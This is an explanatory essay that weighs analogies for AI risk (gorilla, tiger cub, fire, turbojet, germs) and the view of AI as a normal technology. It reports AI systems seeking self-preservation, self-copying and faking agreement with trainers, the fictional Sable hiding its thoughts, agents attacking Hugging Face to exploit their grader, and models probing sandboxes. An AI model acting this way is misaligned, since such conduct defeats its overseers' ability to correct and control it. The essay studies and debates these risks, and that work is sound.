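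Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, describes what he calls the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only as far as people allow. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of their future after creating machines more intelligent than themselves. Bostrom uses the same comparison, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. Bostrom's reasoning is in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book. He argues that humans owe their dominance to their brains, not to strong muscles or sharp teeth.

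The comparison also shows that a more intelligent species can ruin a less intelligent one without hating it. Loggers who clear a forest may have nothing against the gorillas in it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if powerful AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

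One good reply is that gorillas faced a single dominant species, whereas people could have many AI systems that check one another. If one company's system tried to seize power, its rivals' systems might expose or stop it. Tegmark doubts that such a balance would last. He suggests that the AIs might merge or that the most intelligent might take over, citing a long historical trend towards coordination on ever larger scales. Hanson answers that such a slow trend hardly implies that one AI will quickly take over the world.

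Hanson is probably right that a single winner isn't inevitable, but competing AI systems would protect people only if some of them worked on people's behalf. Human nations have competed for centuries, and this has not restored the gorillas' forests. The AI systems would also have to fail in different ways, because a shared flaw could make the protective systems fail along with the ones they were guarding against. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face attack together, although agents from the same company are a poor test of whether rival systems would cooperate.

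Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, prefers to compare AI to a tiger cub. In a 2025 CBS interview, he said that anyone with a cute tiger cub should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. The owner begins with all the power and gradually loses it, so experience with the cub is a bad guide to living with the adult. The tiger illustrates this loss of control better than the gorilla does, because gorillas never controlled humans. But AI developers choose how to train their systems and can inspect them in ways that no tiger's owner can, and some critics object to any reasoning about AI from animals. Hinton himself has pointed to an encouraging exception among humans. A baby has considerable control over its far more intelligent mother because she cares about it.

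### Where the goals might come from

Yoshua Bengio says the danger lies in building agents, because they pursue goals. "All of these scenarios come because we build machines that are agents," he told a conference in Montreal, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve the goal after somebody switches it off. In another talk, Bengio explained that it may also have a reason to copy itself, since copies with the same goal can continue the work. It may pretend to agree with its trainers so that they don't replace its goals. Nobody has to program these behaviors, because they are useful steps towards many different goals.

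*Superintelligence* makes two broader claims that support this reasoning. The "orthogonality thesis" is that a system could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. The "instrumental convergence thesis" is that systems with very different final goals would still tend to seek some of the same things, including resources and their own survival. If both are true, developers cannot count on intelligence to produce good behaviour, and even a harmless-sounding goal could bring a system into conflict with people. But both claims are about what is possible or likely for systems that pursue their goals relentlessly, and neither shows that current training methods produce such systems.

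According to The Spectator, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow AIs instead of crafting them, and that nobody understands how the results work inside. They write that "you don't get what you train for", because rewarding certain behaviour cannot guarantee that a system ends up with the goals its trainers intended. They expect a superintelligence to have goals utterly foreign to ours, and they want an international treaty to stop work that could produce one.

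Evolution offers one example of the mismatch that worries them, between what a process selects for and what the resulting minds want. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark observes that evolution gave people sexual desire because it led to reproduction, and that people now use birth control to satisfy the desire without having children. Hanson replies that evolution hasn't stopped, and that over a longer run it can select against people who rebel in this way. By the same reasoning, developers could find unwanted goals in an AI and train them away, but only while the system still allowed it. The example therefore leads back to whether people would keep control long enough to correct their mistakes.

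Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the task to three kinds of engineering: space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but they cannot bring it back after launch. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because software on the ground produced thruster data in imperial units when the navigators expected metric ones. The mistake would have been trivial to correct before it mattered. Similarly, AI developers can test a system only while it is too weak to overpower them, but they need to know how it will behave once it is strong enough to do so.

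A nuclear reactor shows how speed and narrow margins can make a technology unforgiving. Operators can control it only because a small share of its neutrons, less than 1%, emerges after a delay. Without that delay, the reaction would grow far too quickly for them to adjust it. In computer security, the difficulty is that an attacker will search for the strange input that breaks a program, even if an ordinary user might never type it. A superintelligence that wanted to escape would search its developers' safeguards in the same way, and this is where it would differ most from fire.

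Engineers sometimes repair machines that seem out of reach. Astronauts corrected the Hubble Space Telescope's blurred vision in 1993, and in 2024 NASA fixed the garbled data from Voyager 1, about 24 billion kilometres away, by remotely moving some of its software. But Hubble didn't resist the astronauts, and Voyager still obeyed commands. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to resist repair and disobey commands. They base this on their argument about goals. Their engineering comparisons explain why it is hard to succeed on the first attempt, but don't establish that there will be only one attempt.

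Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, rejects the argument about goals. He told The Spectator that AI cannot think and has no goals of its own, that people could escape a killer robot by shutting a door, and that deploying robots takes so long that we would have time to stop a malevolent AI. His point about shutting a door is a weak reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, because in their story an AI called Sable gets most of its early help from people it pays or manipulates. His point about time is stronger, since even a brilliant machine would need factories and supplies, and somebody might notice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved as though they had a goal, whatever was happening inside them, but satisfying a test's grader is a much narrower goal than running the world.

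The best form of the objection may be that AI systems could pursue goals without ever developing the broad, lasting goals, indifferent to human welfare, that the argument requires. Bengio suggests that some of the self-preservation that researchers have seen in AI systems comes from training on human writing, in which people try to stay alive. If so, the systems are less alien than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and they might also pick up some of the decency in that writing. This is only partly reassuring, because people with great power are not reliably decent.

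Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) objects that a lot would have to go "consistently and infallibly wrong" for AI to destroy humanity. Bengio partly agrees, saying that an AI's small mistake might kill somebody, but that getting rid of humanity would take many coordinated actions over a long period, perhaps by many AIs. On his account, people would have more than one chance to interrupt it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a clever opponent wouldn't act openly until it was too late to stop, which is why Sable, their fictional AI, hides its thoughts from its engineers. The disagreement is partly about whether an AI would become capable of carrying out such a plan before it became good at concealing one.

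Bengio proposes building a "scientist AI" that understands the world but has no goals of its own. He hopes it could predict when an agent's proposed action would cause harm and block that action. He compares it to a prison guard, who must be honest even if the prisoner lies. He concedes that it isn't obvious anyone can build such a system, and that people could still misuse it to gain power. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to keep building agents, because systems that can plan and act over long periods can do more of the work they now pay people to do.

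## The view that AI is an ordinary technology

Some critics reject the comparisons with bombs and tiger cubs because they don't believe that building capable AI is especially dangerous. They prefer to compare it to the jet engine or electricity. They have three arguments, which people often treat as one: engineers will make AI safe as they have made other machines safe; its effects will arrive slowly enough for people to manage them; and talk of extinction mostly helps the companies that build AI, or draws attention away from harm it is already doing. Any of these could be right while the others are wrong. For example, AI could spread slowly whether or not the executives who warn of extinction are sincere.

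### Safe by engineering

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton but disagrees with them about how dangerous AI is. In June 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, since nobody had invented the turbojet yet and engineers eventually made it incredibly reliable. He added that AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that if people realise a system isn't safe, "you just don't build it".

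LeCun also told the Financial Times that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them, according to Gizmodo. In 2023, he joked on Twitter about how the public would react to the invention of the ballpoint pen, with people demanding a ban because someone could write misinformation with it and a pencil tycoon wanting the government to license pen makers. The pen is a weaker comparison than the turbojet because a pen does nothing unless someone is using it.

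The history of jets supports LeCun only in part. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in 1930, and the first jet aircraft flew nine years later. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators repeatedly pressurized a Comet's fuselage in a water tank until the metal cracked from fatigue. Jets became very safe, but only after manufacturers had learned from crashes, so the comparison assumes that people will survive AI's early failures. Engineers had been studying metal fatigue since the 1840s, when railway axles kept breaking. Detailed rules for jets would probably have been useless in 1930, but research that would later make them safer was already under way.

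LeCun agrees with many safety researchers that the language models behind today's chatbots are uncontrollable, but thinks they aren't powerful enough to be a threat, according to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expects human-level AI within five to ten years, probably from a different design with built-in goals and guardrails, and he compares the remaining risk to that of flying, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. His optimism therefore depends on developers switching to this other design. Meanwhile, companies have turned language models into agents, and hundreds of these attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack was nowhere near a threat to humanity, but it makes the models' limited power less reassuring.

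His off switch wouldn't work for the open-source AI that he strongly advocates, because developers can't withdraw weights they have published. Developers also can't easily decide against building an unsafe system, because they often need to build it to find out whether it is safe. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-6.1 Astra only after building it.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, denies that AI could have goals. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "profound category error". He says AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a heat-seeking missile pursues a target without being alive. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of the essay, points out that Andreessen also promises every child an AI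 tutor with infinite compassion. If attributing bad motives to code is a mistake, attributing compassion to it presumably is too.

Andreessen thinks the fear of AI repeats a very old story. He says the Greeks told it about Prometheus, Mary Shelley retold it in *Frankenstein*, and Hollywood retold it in the *Terminator* films. He grants that fire can burn down entire cities, but says the myth leaves out the far greater benefits of technology and stirs up emotion instead of reasoned analysis. In a manifesto his firm, a16z, published later that year, he wrote that the myth "haunts our nightmares".

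The writer Virginia Postrel, who shares his enthusiasm for technology, thinks he has the myth backwards. In PRINT's *The Myth of Prometheus is Not a Cautionary Tale*, she points out that Prometheus stole fire to save humanity, which Zeus planned to destroy, and that the Greeks honoured Prometheus. She draws on the play *Prometheus Bound*, but in Hesiod's older version Zeus takes revenge on humans by sending Pandora, who releases the world's evils, so some Greeks did think the gift brought harm. Whichever version one prefers, a fear that is thousands of years old may still be justified.

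Andreessen also says that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a new technology. Alexander Fleming did in his 1945 Nobel lecture, when he warned that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. Past panics show that alarm is often mistaken, but not which alarms to ignore. Andreessen makes a stronger point when he asks what evidence would prove the pessimists wrong. Optimists should also say what evidence would prove them wrong, and some have tried.

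### Slow enough to manage

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a careful case for treating AI as ordinary in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. Such technologies can transform society, but only over decades, and people can stay in control of them.

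"AI as Normal Technology" divides a technology's progress into four parts. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, sometimes with the help of new laws and kinds of organisation. A laboratory can speed up invention without speeding up the rest. Electricity, for example, did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners didn't benefit much until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

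Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowest in its most dangerous uses. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but a doctor who still needs the prediction hasn't prescribed them yet. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to be cautious.

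The economic evidence mostly supports this view so far. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are more than two years old. In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, who rejects its proponents' views on safety, agreed that average economic growth and unemployment below 5% were what one would expect from a normal technology. Brooks, the roboticist, thinks it takes "essentially a human lifetime" to deploy a technology widely enough to reshape the world's economy.

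On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. An AI could be very good at finding flaws in banking software and still have no access to a bank's systems. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a very capable system will inevitably gain power, so they focus on making it use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to stop it from gaining power. They recommend methods that engineers already use elsewhere, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety limit.

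They also expect organisations to weed out dangerous systems early. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. A cleverer system might behave well until it had power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to help detect it. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that nobody understands those internals well enough.

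The Hugging Face attack counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. OpenAI was still testing the agents that carried it out, and nobody had given them access to Hugging Face's systems. The agents' capability gave them a small amount of power that no organisation had decided to grant. But breaking into a company is very far from taking over a country, and tighter limits on the agents' access, of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, might have prevented the attack.

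OpenAI's solution to a famous mathematical problem in 2026 is less of a difficulty for the view that AI is a normal technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) predicts gradual effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so a new breakthrough counts against people who thought AI research would stall, but not against this view. This is consistent, but it also makes the view harder to test.

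"AI as Normal Technology" makes two predictions that could prove wrong. The first is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be and skilled people are already close to that limit. The second is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. An AI could win debates, or raise more for charity than professional fundraisers, without refuting the second prediction, because people often give to charity willingly. A better test would be whether it could persuade a prison guard to unlock the cells.

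In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect people to have time to respond because AI depends on them for electricity, chips and data centres. Before an AI could do without humans, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and each major step would give people a chance to intervene. But that helps only if people are willing to stop, and companies have strong commercial reasons to automate each of these industries.

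They also reject the reasoning behind the gorilla comparison, that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. About 370 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped cause a mass extinction, which killed off many animals more intelligent than any plant. This correction is fair but not very comforting, because it means that something can wipe out other species by changing the conditions they live in, without being clever or hostile.

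### Resilience, and what slow adoption leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made it clearer that slow adoption doesn't protect people from every danger. They replied to Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which they wrote before the Hugging Face attack. They point out that an employer has to reorganise work before AI can replace many employees, but an attacker can use AI straight away. The danger from misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

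Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its new abilities can surprise even its developers. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI resembles past technologies. This is a good objection to the word "normal", but Narayanan and Kapoor could largely accept it and still defend their policies, which the essay says may be correct.

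Those policies favour resilience, which means limiting and repairing harm after failures instead of restricting the technology. Much of the work must be done in advance. Governments can help schools and hospitals find weaknesses in their software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and protect whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that cybersecurity improved in this way. Programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

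Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nonproliferation, or keeping a dangerous technology in few hands, would be very hard to enforce for AI, because the main techniques are public knowledge and the models anyone can download are only months behind the best. It could also make failures worse. If most applications relied on a few models, a flaw in one of them would expose everyone who used it, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people ran Microsoft Windows.

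Resilience is little help against an irreparable failure. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of the measures they favour, such as encouraging companies to publish their models, could make a superintelligence harder to control if their view of the future is wrong. They also admit that the American government has done little of the necessary work. People may be able to manage the risks of AI, but only if someone funds the preparations.

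### Who profits from the warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included leaders of the AI industry. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) used the comparison with fire to criticize these leaders, warning against Prometheans who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters". They argued that the regulations these leaders were proposing would further entrench the leaders' own power.

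They also argued that signatories who believed existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once, while those who thought the danger was remote should prioritise more urgent harms. This leaves out Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would only help less cautious rivals. An outsider can't easily tell whether that argument is a sincere judgment or a convenient excuse.

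Andreessen makes the charge of self-interest by comparing AI regulation to the US ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought alcohol was destroying society, while bootleggers profited from selling it illegally. He thinks some AI executives are like the bootleggers and want regulations that will keep out new competitors. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, made a similar accusation in Paris in June 2025, when he said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei has denied this.

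*Nature* made almost the opposite accusation in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023). It claimed that the spectre of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it encourages investment and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Talk of extinction can't easily be a scheme both to bring in regulation and to avoid it, unless companies want strict rules for future superintelligence and lax ones for the products they sell now.

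Commercial interest also doesn't explain everyone who warns about AI. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak openly about the risks, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026. Bengio and Russell are professors. Andreessen answers that universities and think tanks pay people to be alarmed about AI. That may be true of some of them, but it hardly explains why someone would leave a job in the industry. In a 2023 Yale survey, which Taylor also reported, 42% of 119 chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. Their opinions are weak evidence about AI, but those surveyed included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, whose main business isn't selling AI.

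The people who dismiss the danger have interests too. Andreessen invests in AI companies, Huang sells them chips, and LeCun was working for Meta when he made his remarks about turbojets. These interests are a reason to check their claims, but they don't make the claims false. The warning about firefighters is still useful because it concerns who should write and enforce the rules, which matters even if the executives are sincere.

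### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Even sincere warnings about AI can do harm. In May 2026 LeCun called chief executives' predictions of mass job losses "extremely destructive" and said they were making high school students depressed (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). Richards and colleagues object more broadly to talk of extinction. They argue that governments pass a limited number of laws each year and researchers have limited time, so attention to a rogue superintelligence may reduce work on surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and the treatment of workers.

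Experiments would have to test whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms. As an argument about policy, the complaint is strongest when reducing one kind of harm could worsen another. Limits on publishing AI models might reduce the risk of losing control of them, but could also protect monopolies and make the industry less transparent. Other measures help with both kinds of harm, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend whatever the future of AI. A legal scholar reviewing their work in Jotwell adds that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation, so treating AI as ordinary doesn't mean leaving it unregulated.

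Richards and colleagues compare the case for making extinction from AI a priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it would outweigh every other concern. They think some research on extinction should continue but shouldn't have the same priority as work on pandemics or nuclear war. They point out that people spend relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes, although asteroids have hit the Earth before.

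The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies to critics of this kind with a rule he calls "big bang, low bar". The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven crew. NASA's managers had said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the agency put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

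Price's argument doesn't depend on an infinite loss. Eight billion deaths is a finite number, so a low enough probability would justify ignoring the danger, and he asks how low it would have to be. He estimates that commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He suggests that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Richards and colleagues call extinction "extremely unlikely", which could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. LeCun's comparison with aircraft therefore sets a very demanding standard for AI developers, though Price doesn't say what would count as a flight, and the total risk allowed would be very different if the limit applied to each conversation rather than each new model.

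Taking a danger seriously need not mean making it the world's top priority. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then kept measuring its path until they could rule out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, as the asteroid was, because further research might show that the risk is zero. They want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty, and Price could agree with that.

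Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Price more about where the burden of proof should lie. Price places it on people who want to set the danger aside, because wrongly ignoring it could kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping AI in few hands could itself make a catastrophe more likely. If there is even a small chance that they are right, Price's low bar for taking a danger seriously applies to those restrictions as well as to AI.

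## The view that comparisons prove nothing about AI risk

People on every side of this dispute argue by comparison. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, Hinton to a tiger cub and Pichai to fire. Some critics object to arguing this way, whatever they think of the danger, and want people to explain how an AI system might cause harm instead of saying what it resembles.

The researcher Matthew Barnett made this complaint in 2024, before he co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate human work. He had collected comparisons made by well-known people. Russell had said that building AI was a little like inviting a superior alien species to serve us forever. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that predicting AI's behaviour was like predicting an octopus's if octopuses didn't exist yet and biologists could study only sea snails.

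Barnett thinks that such comparisons establish almost nothing about real AI systems, but that people treat them as evidence anyway. Listeners also pick up detailed assumptions that nobody has defended. Someone who hears AI compared to aliens may imagine beings that share no history with humans, don't understand human concepts and will do anything to achieve a single aim. Whether future AI will have any of those features is an open question, and the speaker may not have meant to claim that it will.

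Barnett also thinks people choose comparisons for the feeling they produce. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, once relayed a comparison with raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't pick a golden retriever. He grants that the chimpanzee shows a carefully raised AI *could* turn out dangerous, but argues that to show this is likely, someone would have to collect and count all the relevant cases, including retrievers.

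### Parrots, paperclips and germs

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, has objected to comparisons that make AI sound trivial as well as to those that make it sound frightening. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023), he discusses "stochastic parrot", a name some researchers gave language models because, they argued, the models stitch words together without reference to meaning. He responds by comparing two versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The smaller version gave the correct next word, or piece of a word, a probability of roughly 14%, and the larger one about 17.7%. The larger version was only slightly better at predicting text, but it subtracted three-digit numbers with 94.2% accuracy, against 9.2% for the smaller one, a gap that nobody who thought of both as parrots would have expected.

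A metaphor can be clear and memorable even if what it describes will never happen. Barak, for example, quite likes the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He says it conveys its scenario well, but he doubts the scenario because he expects highly intelligent systems to have several competing goals.

Barak was less persuasive about the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got his wish. People use the story to warn that an AI may follow the letter of an instruction and defeat its purpose. Barak found it hard to believe that this problem would be insurmountable, since machine-learning researchers had well-understood ways to stop a system from over-pursuing an imperfect measure of success. Three years later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to exploit the program that was grading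 them. OpenAI may yet solve the problem, but this case supports the Midas warning more than it supports Barak's confidence.

Barak's objection to treating AI as a new species has lasted better. He accepts that somebody will eventually build an AI that resembles an individual creature, but he doubts that the description will fit all powerful AIs, or even most of them. He also disagrees with the gorilla comparison's usual implication that intelligence is a single quantity, like height, on which one species outranks another. Even mathematicians can't rank one another on a single scale, because each can prove things that others can't. Barak accepts claims of the form "This aspect of AI is like X", but he is wary of claims that AI as a whole is like anything.

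David Manheim, who has worked on both biological and AI risks, applies similar scepticism to a comparison that many experts take seriously. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, he points out that a germ has to attack a body, which changes little, has evolved defences and is heavily researched. A dangerous AI could attack computers, power grids, courts, elections or the economy, few of which were designed to withstand it. Laboratories that handle germs also have decades of safety rules, which staff tend to follow because they would be among the first to fall ill, whereas AI developers have no such personal reason to be careful.

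Most of the differences Manheim lists make AI look harder to manage than disease, and he doesn't intend them as reassurance. Some have narrowed since he wrote. No authority was then in place to receive reports of AI incidents, but California and the European Union now require some developers to report them.

In the comments below the essay, one reader objected that it makes no sense to ask whether the differences between two things outweigh the similarities. The reader and Manheim, for example, are very alike in anatomy but probably quite different in their taste in films. The reader argued that a difference matters only if it undermines the point someone is making. Manheim replied that careful people may reason this way but most don't. He is happy for someone to say that COVID-19 showed the need to act early against anything that grows exponentially, but he strongly opposes the general claim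 that governments should regulate AI as they regulate germs. The two disagree less than they seem to, because the example Manheim accepts also names the feature that the comparison relies on. Philosophers have tried to turn this advice into a test.

### How philosophers judge a comparison

Philosophers were studying arguments by analogy long before anyone applied them to AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes one from 1785, in which the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued for life on other planets by comparing them to the Earth. They orbit the sun as the Earth does, they turn on an axis, and several have moons, so he thought it not unreasonable that they had inhabitants.

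The economist John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between source and target the *positive analogy* and the known differences the *negative analogy*. Features of the source that the target may or may not share, such as life in Reid's example, form the *neutral analogy*. An argument by analogy claims that the target has one of these uncertain features.

The strength of an analogy can't be judged by counting the similarities and subtracting the differences, because many of them are irrelevant. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes life on Mars seem a little more plausible. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does today. But the analogy supports life on ancient Mars more strongly, because cold makes life harder and the warmer planet was probably a better home for microbes.

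In a 1966 book, the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse set three requirements for arguments from analogy. First, the source and target must share some observable features. Second, those features must be causally connected, in the source, to the further feature that the argument is about, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. Third, the source and target must not differ in anything essential to that connection. Physicists once learned a great deal by treating heat as a fluid that flows through solids. On Hesse's view, this comparison became unacceptable when they discovered that the total amount of heat can change, because the theory of fluids depended on the total staying the same.

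The Canadian philosopher Paul Bartha considers Hesse's rules too strict in some ways and too dependent on overall resemblance in others. According to *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, he wanted to focus on the links between the shared features and the conclusion. He requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature being inferred, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to break it. The connection need not be causal, and could instead be a strong correlation or, in mathematics, a proof.

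Even a good analogy may show only that an idea is plausible, which can mean either that it has some probability of being true or that it deserves investigation. Many arguments about AI show at most that an idea deserves investigation, but people repeat them as though they had established a probability.

Bartha's conditions help with Barnett's question about the golden retriever. Retrievers are gentle largely because people spent many generations breeding the dogs that were easiest to live with. A chimpanzee raised in a family home keeps the dispositions of a wild species, because upbringing doesn't change what it inherited. Which animal is the better comparison for AI depends on whether training is more like breeding or upbringing. Training alters the model itself, and developers discard versions that behave badly, which favours the retriever. But a breeder can watch a dog grow up before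 breeding from it, whereas no developer has yet seen how a superintelligence behaves.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for offering parables where readers might expect experiments. In their chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals, Yudkowsky and Soares include a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company. They also rely on a comparison with evolution, which produced humans who enjoy ice cream, a taste nobody could easily have predicted.

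Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can shape what an animal wants only through its genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life. Developers train most current AI by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts all the numbers inside a model to reduce its errors. Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is closer than evolution to the way a person learns. A child raised in a society where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

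This is a proper objection by Bartha's standard, because it identifies a difference in the process that is supposed to produce the unwanted goals. It doesn't settle the matter, because gradient descent rewards what a model does, and several different motives could produce the same behaviour during training. Lending at interest isn't an entirely comforting example either. The medieval Church forbade it, and bankers who called themselves good Christians hid the interest in the exchange rates they charged on foreign currency.

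### Testing the comparison with fire

The four meanings of "fire" support different conclusions, so the comparison has to be judged separately for each meaning. The table lists six features of fire and, for each one, whether AI shares it, the evidence, and what depends on the answer.

| Feature | Fire | Current AI | Evidence about AI | Conclusion that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads by itself | Yes | Partly. Agents can act on systems that nobody assigned to them, but mostly people do the copying. | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In Apollo's staged test, a model tried to copy itself. | One person's mistake could harm people who never used the system. |
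| Needs fuel that can be withheld | Yes | Yes for the largest models, which need many specialised chips. Much less so for small models that anyone can download. | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026. Nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them. | People could stop a runaway system or enforce a pause. |
| Physically well understood | Yes, since the late 1700s | No. Engineers understand the chips and the training procedure, but often can't explain a model's behaviour. | Pichai called AI a "black box" in 2023. OpenAI's tests missed unwanted actions by its long-running model in 2026. | Engineers could predict failures before they happen. |
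| Has goals | No | Agents pursue the tasks they are given and look for ways round obstacles. Nobody has shown that they have broad, lasting goals of their own. | The same long-running model sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. | Barriers that work today would keep working. |
| Harm is visible and local | Usually | Often neither | By late October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. | People would learn from accidents in time. |
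| Useful nearly everywhere | Yes | Increasingly | 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, though for a small share of their working hours. | Giving AI up would cost a great deal, so bans would be hard to sustain. |

The evidence is uneven. Pichai's remark is more than three years old, and the survey is older than many of the agents now in use. Much of the rest comes from OpenAI, which may look worse than some of its rivals because it discloses more.

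A fire's spread also depends on its fuel, because each burning object heats the next one and the fire stops where there is nothing left to burn. Software can spread in a similar way without having any goals. In 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, released a small program meant to copy itself quietly from one computer to another. A design mistake made it copy itself far too often, and by a common estimate it disabled about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris's program could run on ordinary computers, but a frontier model needs far more compute, meaning the specialised chips and processing power that train and run AI. It would therefore lack fuel across much of the internet. However, engineers keep making capable models smaller and cheaper to run, and this protection will shrink if they continue.

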